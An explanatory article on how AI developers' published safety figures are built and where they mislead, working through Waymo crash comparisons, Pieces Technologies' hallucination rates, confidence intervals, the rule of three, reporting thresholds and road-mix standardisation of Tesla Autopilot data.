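# Statistical pitfalls in safety comparisons published by AI developers

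## How a developer's safety comparison is put together

Companies that sell automated vehicles, medical software or chatbots often publish figures that compare their product's safety with a baseline, such as human drivers, a hospital's existing records or the previous version of the same model. The figure is usually a single percentage, and the company makes several choices in the short calculation that produces it.

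Three examples show how much these comparisons vary. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 271.3 million miles to June 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas firm whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' care, announced that the software had a "severe hallucination rate" (serious false statements) of less than 0.1%, and compared this with studies that found serious errors in up to 10% of patient records. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80% drop in chatbot responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour in mental health conversations.

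All three claims have the same parts. The *event* is the bad outcome being counted, and *exposure* is the amount of activity in which it could have happened. Each claim also covers some conditions and leaves out others, and it combines groups in some way. The *baseline* is the rate the company compares with its own.

| Part | Waymo | Pieces Technologies | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Crash in which anyone is hurt, whoever was at fault | "Severe" hallucination in a summary | Response not fully in line with OpenAI's own guidelines |
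| Exposure | 271.3 million miles with no human driver | More than 1 million summaries | Responses in challenging conversations |
| Conditions | Surface streets in five urban areas | Inpatient care at client hospitals | Recent ChatGPT traffic |
| Aggregation | All cities and software versions together | All medical specialties together | A range across three topics |
| Baseline | Human drivers in the same areas | Patient records in unnamed studies | The GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025 |

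Laying a claim out like this can be enough to reveal a problem. Pieces Technologies compared its rate of errors per summary with a baseline rate of errors per patient record. The million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each. If 0.1% of summaries contained a severe error, and the errors fell at random, about 1.4% of patients would have at least one. The baseline of 10% is about seven times that rate, whereas the announcement suggests a hundredfold gap. It is also unclear whether a "severe hallucination" and a "serious factual error" are the same kind of mistake.

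### From a count to a percentage

An event rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. The rate ratio is the product's event rate divided by the baseline's, and the percentage reduction is whatever the ratio lacks of 1. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in 49.957 million driverless Waymo miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 such crashes per million miles. The whole calculation takes three lines:

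- Event rate: 64 ÷ 49.957 = 1.28 crashes per million miles
- Rate ratio: 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32
- Reduction: 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, or 68% lower

Put differently, human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the distance in which Waymo had 64.

A percentage reduction doesn't show the level of risk. A fall from 4 events per million to 1 and a fall from 4 per hundred to 1 are both 75% reductions, but most people would worry only about the second risk. Inverting the rate into miles per crash creates a different problem, because equal gains in miles can mean different reductions in crashes. In an example Waymo takes from a published checklist for such studies, a gain of 250,000 miles per crash cuts crashes by 25% when the starting point is 750,000 miles, and by 50% when it is 250,000.

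The 64 crashes also depend partly on luck. If the same cars had driven the same distance again, they might have had 55 crashes, or 72. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. Teoh and colleagues give an interval of 0.25 to 0.40 for the ratio of 0.32, so the reduction could plausibly be anything from 60% to 75%.

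The interval's width comes almost entirely from chance variation in the count of 64, as an approximate calculation shows. Independent, infrequent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the typical chance variation is the square root of the count, here 8, or an eighth of the total. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times that far in each direction. On a logarithmic scale, that means dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.28, and doing so with the unrounded ratio of 0.316 gives 0.25 and 0.40 again. The human data, with some 900,000 crashes, add next to nothing to the uncertainty.

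So the width of the interval depends on the number of events in the smaller group, and rare events give wide intervals however many miles are driven. The same 49.957 million miles included three crashes with cyclists. Their ratio is 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with both a 62% reduction and nearly four times the human rate. More human data would not help. Waymo shows this with 34 of its own airbag crashes. Once the human benchmark has more than 100 million miles, adding billions more leaves the interval almost unchanged.

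A small count can still show the direction of a difference if the baseline count is much larger. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or "55 fewer" in absolute terms, which implies about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the interval for the reduction is roughly 85 to 99%. That interval is too wide to distinguish a 95% reduction from a 90% one, but chance is not a credible explanation for the whole gap.

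But the interval accounts only for chance. If the two sides of the comparison count different things or drive on different roads, a narrow interval will still surround the wrong number. Waymo's human injury benchmark, for instance, includes an estimated correction for unreported crashes, and the company acknowledges that the estimate's uncertainty is not straightforward to compute.

### When there are no events at all

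It is easy to read too much into a record with no bad events. If each trial has a probability *p* of an event, the probability of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small *p* it is very nearly 3/*n*. This approximate upper 95% limit on the risk is called the rule of three.

The rule has been used in drug safety for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect companies to apply it to side effects that never appeared in trials, though it can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. The result is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the actual rate.

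Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 49.957 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 0.060 per million miles. Human drivers in the comparison were involved in fatal crashes at a rate of about 0.022 per million miles, so the data are consistent with a Waymo rate up to 2.7 times as high. At the human rate, a fleet would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

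*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, also raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked, which the formula cannot answer. Pieces Technologies, for example, later advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than 1 in 100,000. To support that with the rule of three, someone would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* mentions 5.4 million summaries, but that is the number the software generated. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the firm picks summaries at random, a second AI system flags those that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. If the second system misses an error, the physician doesn't see it and it isn't counted.

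### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, turned the calculation around. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the human death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and worked out how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that theirs was no higher. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a death and *C* the level of confidence, the distance without any death is

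*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

For 95% confidence, this comes to 275 million miles, by the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the lower bound, for a fleet that never kills anyone. To measure a death rate equal to the human one to within 20%, the fleet would have to accumulate about 96 deaths, and that takes 8.8 billion miles. The most demanding case is closest to what developers actually want to say, namely that their vehicles are better than people. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the true rate of the vehicles. The distance is then

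*n* = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

where 1.645 stands for 95% confidence and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a true improvement of 20% the answer is more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the fleet of 100 cars. With a 5% improvement it is 215 billion. The gap between the two rates sits squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove.

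Young (2020) objected in *Automated Driving System Safety* that calculations like these rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts, and offered another method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters less for the 20% case, in which the fleet would have about 99 deaths. But Kalra and Paddock reserve the normal approximation for more than 30 expected events, and their formula gives fewer than 30 once the improvement exceeds about 31%. The exact mileages are therefore doubtful for a vehicle much safer than human drivers.

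Another criticism is that no developer begins from ignorance. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list made this argument in December 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and suggested asking instead how much the driving adds to what one could already claim from design and testing. The contributor wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this approach.

Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when they wrote, and Waymo has since passed the required distance. But Waymo states that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and its published comparison has no separate category for them.

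### What the developer decides

A company can influence all of this without inventing anything, partly because it holds the data. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage and the others release little or none. Waymo's 49.957 million miles are the company's own figure. Nearly all the crash descriptions the researchers read contained redactions, and some were blank. Companies with good results presumably have more reason to volunteer their mileage, and if so, the published record makes the industry as a whole look safer than it is.

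The company often defines the event as well. Pieces Technologies spent several years building its own severity scale. It said the industry had no standard one, and no one has shown otherwise. OpenAI wrote the guidelines it used to grade its models' responses. It also warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable.

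The choice of when to report a result can also make a product look safer than it is. The maker of a product with no real advantage might be able to choose among 20 independent combinations of outcome and period. If each has a 2.5% chance of showing a "significant" improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Real combinations overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%. Waymo partly addresses this by publishing its benchmarks and methods in advance, evaluating an outcome when it calculates that a significant result may be detectable, and offering its crash list and mileage for download. Choosing a convenient quarter could also hardly produce an 82% reduction. However, the company still decides when an outcome is ready for evaluation.

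### False figures and true answers to other questions

In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that the error rates Pieces Technologies reported were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The firm denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. Their settlement carried no financial penalty but requires the firm to disclose how it defines and calculates any such metric it uses in advertising, according to Healthcare Dive.

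More often, the number is right but readers take it as the answer to a different question. Waymo compares its cars with all human driving in the area, including drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. It says openly that this measures the effect on the status quo and does not establish that the cars are "safe enough". Someone deciding between a robotaxi and a sober, attentive driver needs a different baseline. Teoh and colleagues call both comparisons legitimate, but there is no good public data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. OpenAI's percentages likewise describe how often responses broke the company's guidelines compared with an earlier version, not how many users were harmed.

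An outsider needs the underlying records to show that a figure is false. If the figure is accurate but measures something other than what the reader wants to know, the records will only confirm it, so the reader has to check the definitions, starting with what the company counted as an event.

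## What is counted as a crash, an injury or an error

Two fleets can be equally safe and still have very different crash rates if one has to report every scrape and the other doesn't. Driverless cars and human drivers in the United States are in roughly this position. From 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required companies with driverless cars to report even trivial contacts. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, often $1,000. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a news release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), many drivers don't report even these crashes, for instance to avoid higher insurance premiums. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of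 injury crashes, and both Waymo and Tesla cite these figures.

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads from July 2021 to December 2024, or 7.45 per million miles. The police-reported rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06. Working from the same reports, the institute's researchers found that Waymo crashed 68% less often than people, whereas simply dividing the first rate by the second would make its crash rate appear 83% higher.

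### How 1,692 reports became 64 crashes

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA. Many were duplicates. For example, General Motors and Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned, both filed a report on each Cruise crash. Without the duplicates, there were 977 incidents. The researchers then removed 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes (a parking gate arm coming down on a car, for instance). They also removed two with descriptions too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

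Three researchers each read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The sensors matter because they are exposed, so a light bump can cause costly damage or disable the car. The researchers always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, the researchers took that as a sign that nobody would have called the police. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

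They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, which make up 22% of the 736. Waymo vehicles were involved in 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of those the Waymo had no human driver. The 68% reduction is based on those 64 crashes. The reduction is 81% for crashes with a known injury. Waymo had 14 of these, or 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

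The table shows how much the results depend on the sorting. Teoh and colleagues report only the result in the middle row; the other two are calculated from their counts.

| Driverless Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on public roads | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

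Even with a range that wide, it seems very unlikely that the three readers were wrong often enough to overturn the finding. They would have had to wrongly reject 139 of the 308 driverless crashes they left out, or 45%, to bring Waymo up to the roughly 203 crashes expected at the human rate.

Smaller errors are quite possible, though. The researchers checked their sorting by looking at how often the reports mentioned police involvement. They found it in 16% of the crashes they had rejected, 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the "yes" group. The steady rise suggests that they sorted sensibly. They have weaker evidence for their inference that the method is, if anything, too hard on the driverless cars. Those percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they kept.

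In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written version of the reasonable-person test to the federal reports. The model kept 26.8% of the reports, compared with the 21.6% kept by the three researchers. If Waymo's driverless count grew in the same proportion, from 64 to 79, the reduction would be 61% instead of 68%.

Both methods rely on descriptions written by the companies, which omit some facts. Jang could compare these descriptions with the federal form's separate fields for facts such as airbag deployment. The model missed the deployment in 18% of the crashes that had one because the description never mentioned the airbag. It missed police involvement for the same reason in 46% of the crashes for which the form named a police agency. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by using the form's airbag field.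 The wording can also mislead a reader about who hit whom. The recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the descriptions.

The 81% reduction in injury crashes depends on how crashes of unknown severity are counted. It excludes 7 of the 64 crashes because their reports list the injury severity as unknown. Counting all seven as injury crashes without changing the human figure would lower the reduction to 72%. Counting unknowns as injuries in both figures gives 75%.

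Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their central judgement is subjective, that many descriptions lack detail, and that they may not always have picked the best of several duplicate reports. Reporting thresholds also differ among the states. Arizona's was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human figures for Phoenix probably include more minor crashes, which would make Waymo look better there. The results apply only to Waymo's driverless cars in the places and years studied. The researchers also consider the method unsustainable, since people can't keep reading every description as fleets grow.

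### Waymo's correction to the human side

Waymo handles the same problem by adjusting the human rate instead. It counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, and raises the human rate to allow for injury crashes that people didn't report. If 32% go unreported, the police-reported rate covers only 68% of them, so Waymo divides that rate by 0.68. This gives a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's own cars, which is the 82% reduction it reports.

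It is easy to undo the correction:

- Human rate without it: 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles
- Rate ratio: 0.67 ÷ 2.56 = 0.26
- Reduction: 74%

This comparison is harsh on Waymo because it counts all the injuries reported in Waymo's crashes but only the human crashes reported to the police. Under-reporting therefore accounts for at most about eight percentage points of the 82% reduction. Crashes in which an airbag deployed support the same conclusion, because the reduction is also 82% there and Waymo applies no correction for under-reporting.

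The correction still involves some guesswork, because the 32% is a national estimate and Waymo acknowledges that reporting habits may differ in the cities where it operates. Lowering the Waymo count and raising the human count give almost the same result for injury crashes, 81% and 82%, which is reassuring. But the two analyses cover different periods, and both depend on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so a crash that Waymo failed to report would be missing from both.

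Estimates of how many damage-only crashes go unreported are too uncertain to support a reliable human baseline. Waymo gives NHTSA's estimate as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Adjusting for the first figure multiplies the police count by 2.5, and adjusting for the second multiplies it by 3.3, so the choice changes the human baseline by about a third. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) called this benchmark the "least trustworthy" available and announced that it would stop using it.

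The immediate reason was a June 2025 change in the federal rules. Companies now have to report a damage-only crash if the damage exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if their own car hit the other vehicle. A $500 dent therefore counts when a robotaxi runs into another car, but not when the other car runs into the robotaxi. No set of human crash data is collected under that rule.

The same notes record other changes to what Waymo counts, some of which count against the company. In October 2024, after two outsiders contacted it about its data, Waymo began to include injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes. The company also added a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike and the minibike then tumbled into the path of a Waymo car, although the contact with the car hadn't hurt the rider.

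In June 2025 Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its main results page but kept them in its downloadable files. It explained that police data in California miss many damage-only crashes, which makes the state hard to compare with others. That explanation is reasonable, but the change also removed a less favorable outcome from the page. In a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which Jang cites, the reduction was 55% for police-reported crashes and 80% for injury crashes.

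### A mismatch that hurts the developer

In the February 2026 Fortune article *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) applied unequal definitions to Tesla, this time to the company's disadvantage. Gioino counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles of robotaxi driving in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. The factor of four comes from comparing that with Tesla's figure for the average American driver, which is one "minor collision" every 229,000 miles.

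The 14 crashes, however, come from federal reports. They include two in which a Tesla backed into an object, at 1 mph and 2 mph, and a collision with a bus while the Tesla was standing still. Tesla seems to mean something more violent by a minor collision. *Article 39*, a document supporting Tesla's application for European approval, gives the example of a low-severity collision in which the car's restraint system came close to deploying. A bump at 1 mph would hardly do that, though another of the 14, a 17 mph collision with a fixed object, might. At Tesla's own rate, the average driver would have had 3.5 minor collisions over the same distance. Outsiders can't tell whether the robotaxis had more or fewer, because Tesla redacts the descriptions. The factor of four is therefore unsupported, but this doesn't mean that the robotaxis are safe.

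Gioino also reports that the robotaxis crashed eight times as often as people do, based on one human crash every 500,000 miles. This seems to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. According to figures that Waymo cites, US police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles in 2022, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash every 540,000 miles but one crashed vehicle every 304,000, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using it would reduce the ratio from nearly nine, before Gioino's rounding, to about five. The federal reports would still include minor bumps that drivers would not report to the police.

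### Tow trucks and empty cars

Counting only crashes with some objective sign of severity, such as a tow, can avoid the reporting problem, but Jang shows that it can also mislead. In 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 cases, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. If damage explained the tows, the imbalance should run the other way, since the automated vehicle is disproportionately the stationary one that gets hit. The likelier explanation is that fleet operators tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the only damage is a knocked sensor, while a private owner would drive home with the same damage.

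The definition of a "severe" crash greatly affects the results. Jang compared the share of each crash type among automated and human crashes, not crash rates. When any tow made a crash "severe", the share of reversing crashes was 10.3 times as large for automated vehicles as for human drivers. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, the automated group had no reversing crashes, and its share of same-direction sideswipes fell from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times.

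Empty vehicles bias the comparison in the developer's favour. A car driven by a person always has someone in it to get hurt, whereas a robotaxi often travels empty between passengers. Jang found an injury in 65.6% of human crashes but in only 28.1% of the driverless ones. In occupied driverless cars the share was 43.8%. The calculation is short:

- Gap with all driverless crashes: 0.656 − 0.281 = 0.375
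- Gap with occupied cars only: 0.656 − 0.438 = 0.218
- Part of the gap that disappears: (0.375 − 0.218) ÷ 0.375 = 0.42

About 42% of the apparent difference in severity comes from empty cars. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 80 crashes of occupied cars. Trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route, time of day and speed. The estimate concerns the share of crashes that injure someone, not the number of injury crashes per mile, so it would be wrong to reduce Waymo's 82% by 42%.

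The crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept allow a rough estimate of how much empty cars affect the reduction in injuries per mile. Of the 64 cars, 31 were empty. An injury or an unknown severity was recorded in 6 of the crashes with empty cars and 15 of the 33 with occupied ones. If the empty cars had produced injuries as often as the occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. The 75% reduction, which includes unknown severities on both sides of the comparison, would then shrink to 65%.

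Waymo argues that empty cars don't explain most of the fall in injuries. Its injury count includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and the company says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. If empty cars were the main reason, crashes that set off an airbag should have fallen by less than injuries, but both fell by 82%.

A more basic reply is that an empty car puts fewer people at risk. Teoh and colleagues accept that this may reasonably count as a benefit to the population as a whole, but warn that robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic. At the rates Waymo reports, injury crashes would increase only if more than five robotaxi miles replaced each human-driven mile. But empty trips are irrelevant to a passenger deciding whether to get in, because the car will be occupied.

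### Which crashes belong to the system

Driver assistance adds another difficulty. A person supervises the system and can take over at any moment, so someone has to decide whether to attribute a crash just after a takeover to the system or to the driver. Tesla counts a crash against Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, if the system was active within the five seconds before the crash. The federal order that NHTSA administers uses 30 seconds. At 60 mph, a car covers about 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30.

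In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman quotes Tesla's explanation that its choice allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. In a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators object that dangerous automated driving can force a driver to take over moments before a collision. If "moments" means two or three seconds, Tesla's count already includes those crashes. The objection is stronger for longer sequences, such as when the system steers into the wrong lane and the driver spends ten seconds trying to recover. A 30-second window would include these crashes, along with some unrelated to the system.

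The choice of how long after disengagement a crash still counts as the system's can affect the result twice, because a crash excluded from the system's count may be added to the manual count. Suppose a company uses a 5-second window and records 40 crashes with its system and 100 in manual driving over the same distance, a reduction of 60%. If 10 of the manual crashes happened between 5 and 30 seconds after the system was last active, a 30-second window would change the counts to 50 and 90, and the reduction to 44%. To work out the effect in a real comparison, an outsider would need the time between disengagement and impact for each crash.

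Reporting rules also differ between driver-assistance and driverless systems. Companies have to report a driver-assistance crash to NHTSA only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, property damage can be enough. If a robotaxi fleet has more reported crashes than a driver-assistance system, that is therefore very weak evidence about which is safer.

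Companies learn of some crashes late or not at all. Tesla collects its crash data automatically over the car's wireless connection, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. The senators' letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey, states that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. NHTSA warns that manufacturers may not know about a crash unless the owner contacts them.

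The effect of missing crash data depends on the comparison. If Tesla compares assisted with manual driving in its own cars, both sides lose data in the same way, so the ratio may not change much. If it compares its cars with national figures, the missing data favours Tesla, because police can record a crash even when the car sends no data.

### Errors in medical software

Medicine has no measure of use equivalent to the miles a car has driven. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database of medical device reports, called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events to it, and doctors and patients may report others. The agency warns against calculating rates from the database because many events go unreported and the reports don't show how often people use each device. Twenty reports could come from 10,000 uses or from a million, a hundredfold difference in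 risk. If people report only one event in ten, those 20 reports represent 200 events.

Errors by AI software are probably even easier to miss, because they aren't as obvious as a broken pump. When software overlooks a tumour on a scan, the result looks normal, and if the patient falls ill a year later, the doctor may never connect the illness with the software. A short list of reported events is therefore weak evidence that a diagnostic product is safe. A manufacturer that investigates complaints thoroughly may also look worse than one that doesn't, because it finds more errors to report.

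A company can avoid the reporting problem by checking its software's output directly, but then it has to decide what counts as an error. Besides its "severe" hallucination rate of less than 1 per 100,000, Pieces Technologies advertised a "critical" one of less than 0.001%, which is the same limit, according to Fierce Healthcare. A hospital reading the advertisement would have needed the firm's definitions to know which mistakes counted as critical, severe or neither.

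The firm's settlement with the Texas attorney general did not resolve whether these rates were accurate. The firm rejected the attorney general's allegations about them in a statement reported by Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). It said that the settlement concerned only how it reported error rates under its own severity scale and didn't mention the safety of its products, and that there was no evidence of any danger to the public.

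The company must disclose how it defines and calculates its advertised figures and tell customers about potentially harmful uses of its products, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). The company says the agreement ends after five years, while Law360 describes the company's duty to prove compliance on demand as indefinite. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that the company can have an outside auditor substantiate its figures instead of disclosing how it defines and calculates them.

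Reviewing the 300,000 error-free summaries that the rule of three requires would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each, or about five years of full-time work for one person. A single severe error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 summaries. If reviewers catch only 80% of severe errors, they would need to check 375,000 summaries even if they found none. Before starting, the auditor would also need a definition of "severe" that different reviewers apply in the same way.

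## Comparing unequal exposure to risk

Even if two companies count crashes the same way, one fleet's miles can be riskier than the other's. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) gives crash figures for human drivers in the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States. On surface streets (all roads except freeways), the fatal crash rate in Memphis is 8.4 times the rate in Boston. Across all 50 areas, the fatal crash rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. A system used mainly on freeways around Boston would therefore have a large advantage in a comparison with the national average, regardless of how well it drove.

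Suppose two fleets are equally safe, each with 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 2 per million elsewhere. The first fleet drives 90% of its miles on freeways and has 1.1 crashes per million miles overall. The second drives 30% of its miles on freeways and has 1.7. The first fleet's overall crash rate is 35% lower only because it drives a larger share of its miles on freeways.

Standardisation removes this kind of difference by recalculating both rates for the same mix of driving:

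- Overall rate = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + …
- Standardised rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *r* is the event rate in each subgroup, such as freeways, and *p* is the share of the fleet's own miles in that subgroup. The analyst replaces *p* with *w*, the subgroup's share in a mix of miles that is the same for both fleets. In the example, any choice of *w* makes the two rates equal. This is difficult in practice because companies rarely publish *r* for each subgroup.

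### Autopilot and the freeway

From 2018 Tesla published quarterly crash figures for Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed. Drivers using it travelled 1.46 to 2.35 times as far per crash as people driving Teslas manually with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Averaged over the eleven quarters to March 2021, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower.

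Autopilot was then mostly a freeway system. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimated how much of the 43% came from differences in the roads driven. Tesla did not publish mileage by road type, so Goodall used data from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of other Tesla miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways.

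Tesla didn't publish crash rates by road type either, so Goodall used a national study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of about 3,500 volunteers between 2012 and 2014. After adjustment for age, these drivers had 386 fairly serious crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, or 2.01 times the freeway rate. Goodall assumed that the same ratio held for Teslas, with or without Autopilot. The volunteers drove 28% of their miles on freeways, and Goodall used this as the common mix.

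For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures imply 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. The correction takes two steps:

- Freeway rate: 23.9 ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 22.3
- Rate for the national mix: 22.3 × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) = 38.6

The rate without Autopilot rises only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers already drove on nearly the national mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter therefore falls from 51% to 22%. Averaged over all eleven quarters, it falls from 43% to 10%.

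Autopilot's adjusted advantage varied considerably between quarters. In two quarters of 2019, its adjusted crash rate was 7% and 9% higher than the rate without it. The adjusted advantage averaged 2% over the first six quarters and 19% over the last five. Autopilot may have improved, but a change in where people used it could produce the same pattern, because Goodall applied road shares from early 2018 to the whole period.

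Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, 0.7% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers. Drivers under 25 crash about twice as often per mile as the average driver. Weighting each age group's relative risk by its share gives an average of 0.92 for Tesla owners and 1.02 for all licensed drivers. Adjusting for this difference raises Tesla's crash rates by 11% (1.02 ÷ 0.92).

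This adjustment doesn't affect the comparison between Autopilot and other Tesla driving, because it raises both rates by the same proportion. It does affect comparisons between Teslas and the average American car. Goodall could not make that comparison because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear to match with any national figure.

### How firm is the 10%?

Goodall's correction depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. The national study includes several other ratios, one for each level of crash severity, which Goodall did not try. The results below use these ratios in the same formula, with everything else unchanged. The national mix of roads cancels out of this comparison, so the results depend only on the ratio and on where Tesla drivers used Autopilot.

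| Crashes used for the ratio | Non-freeway rate ÷ freeway rate | Autopilot's crash rate compared with other Tesla driving |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployments | 0.90 | 47% lower |
| All severe crashes, including airbag deployments | 1.83 | 15% lower |
| Severe and police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.01 | 10% lower |
| All crashes, however minor | 3.38 | 30% higher |

The correction makes no real difference in the first row. Airbag crashes were about as frequent on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) as elsewhere (26), so driving more on freeways gave Autopilot no advantage.

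Tesla counted a crash when an airbag or another active restraint deployed, but it also wrote that this definition covered nearly any crash at about 12 mph or more, so Goodall chose a broader category than airbag crashes for the comparison. The crash rates suggest that this category is too broad. Teslas without Autopilot had between 37 and 63 crashes per 100 million miles, depending on the quarter. The national study recorded 27 airbag crashes, 257 severe crashes and 668 crashes in Goodall's category per 100 million miles. If Tesla counted everything in that category, its customers would have crashed about one-fourteenth as often as the national sample in early 2021. Newer cars and older drivers are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

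But the airbag ratio is a poor replacement, because it comes from only about nine crashes, perhaps three of them on freeways. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 3.6, which includes Goodall's 2.01. Much larger police datasets suggest that the true ratio is above 1. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo researchers, compared human crash rates on freeways and surface streets in five urban areas. Surface streets had higher rates in every area and at every severity, including airbag crashes. For crashes with a reported injury, the ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.8. In Goodall's formula, a ratio of 1.7 makes Autopilot's crash rate 19% lower than that of other Tesla driving, and a ratio of 2.8 makes it 14% higher.

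Goodall's own category is also uncertain because it contains roughly 230 crashes. Chance variation in that number alone could put the ratio anywhere between about 1.4 and 2.9, so the adjusted result could be anywhere from 29% lower to 15% higher.

The road shares come from a small study, much of it done around Boston, but they are easier to defend. In research that Goodall cites, drivers of other makes of car did between 81% and 99% of their assisted driving on freeways. Applying those figures to Autopilot would give an advantage of 19% or 4%.

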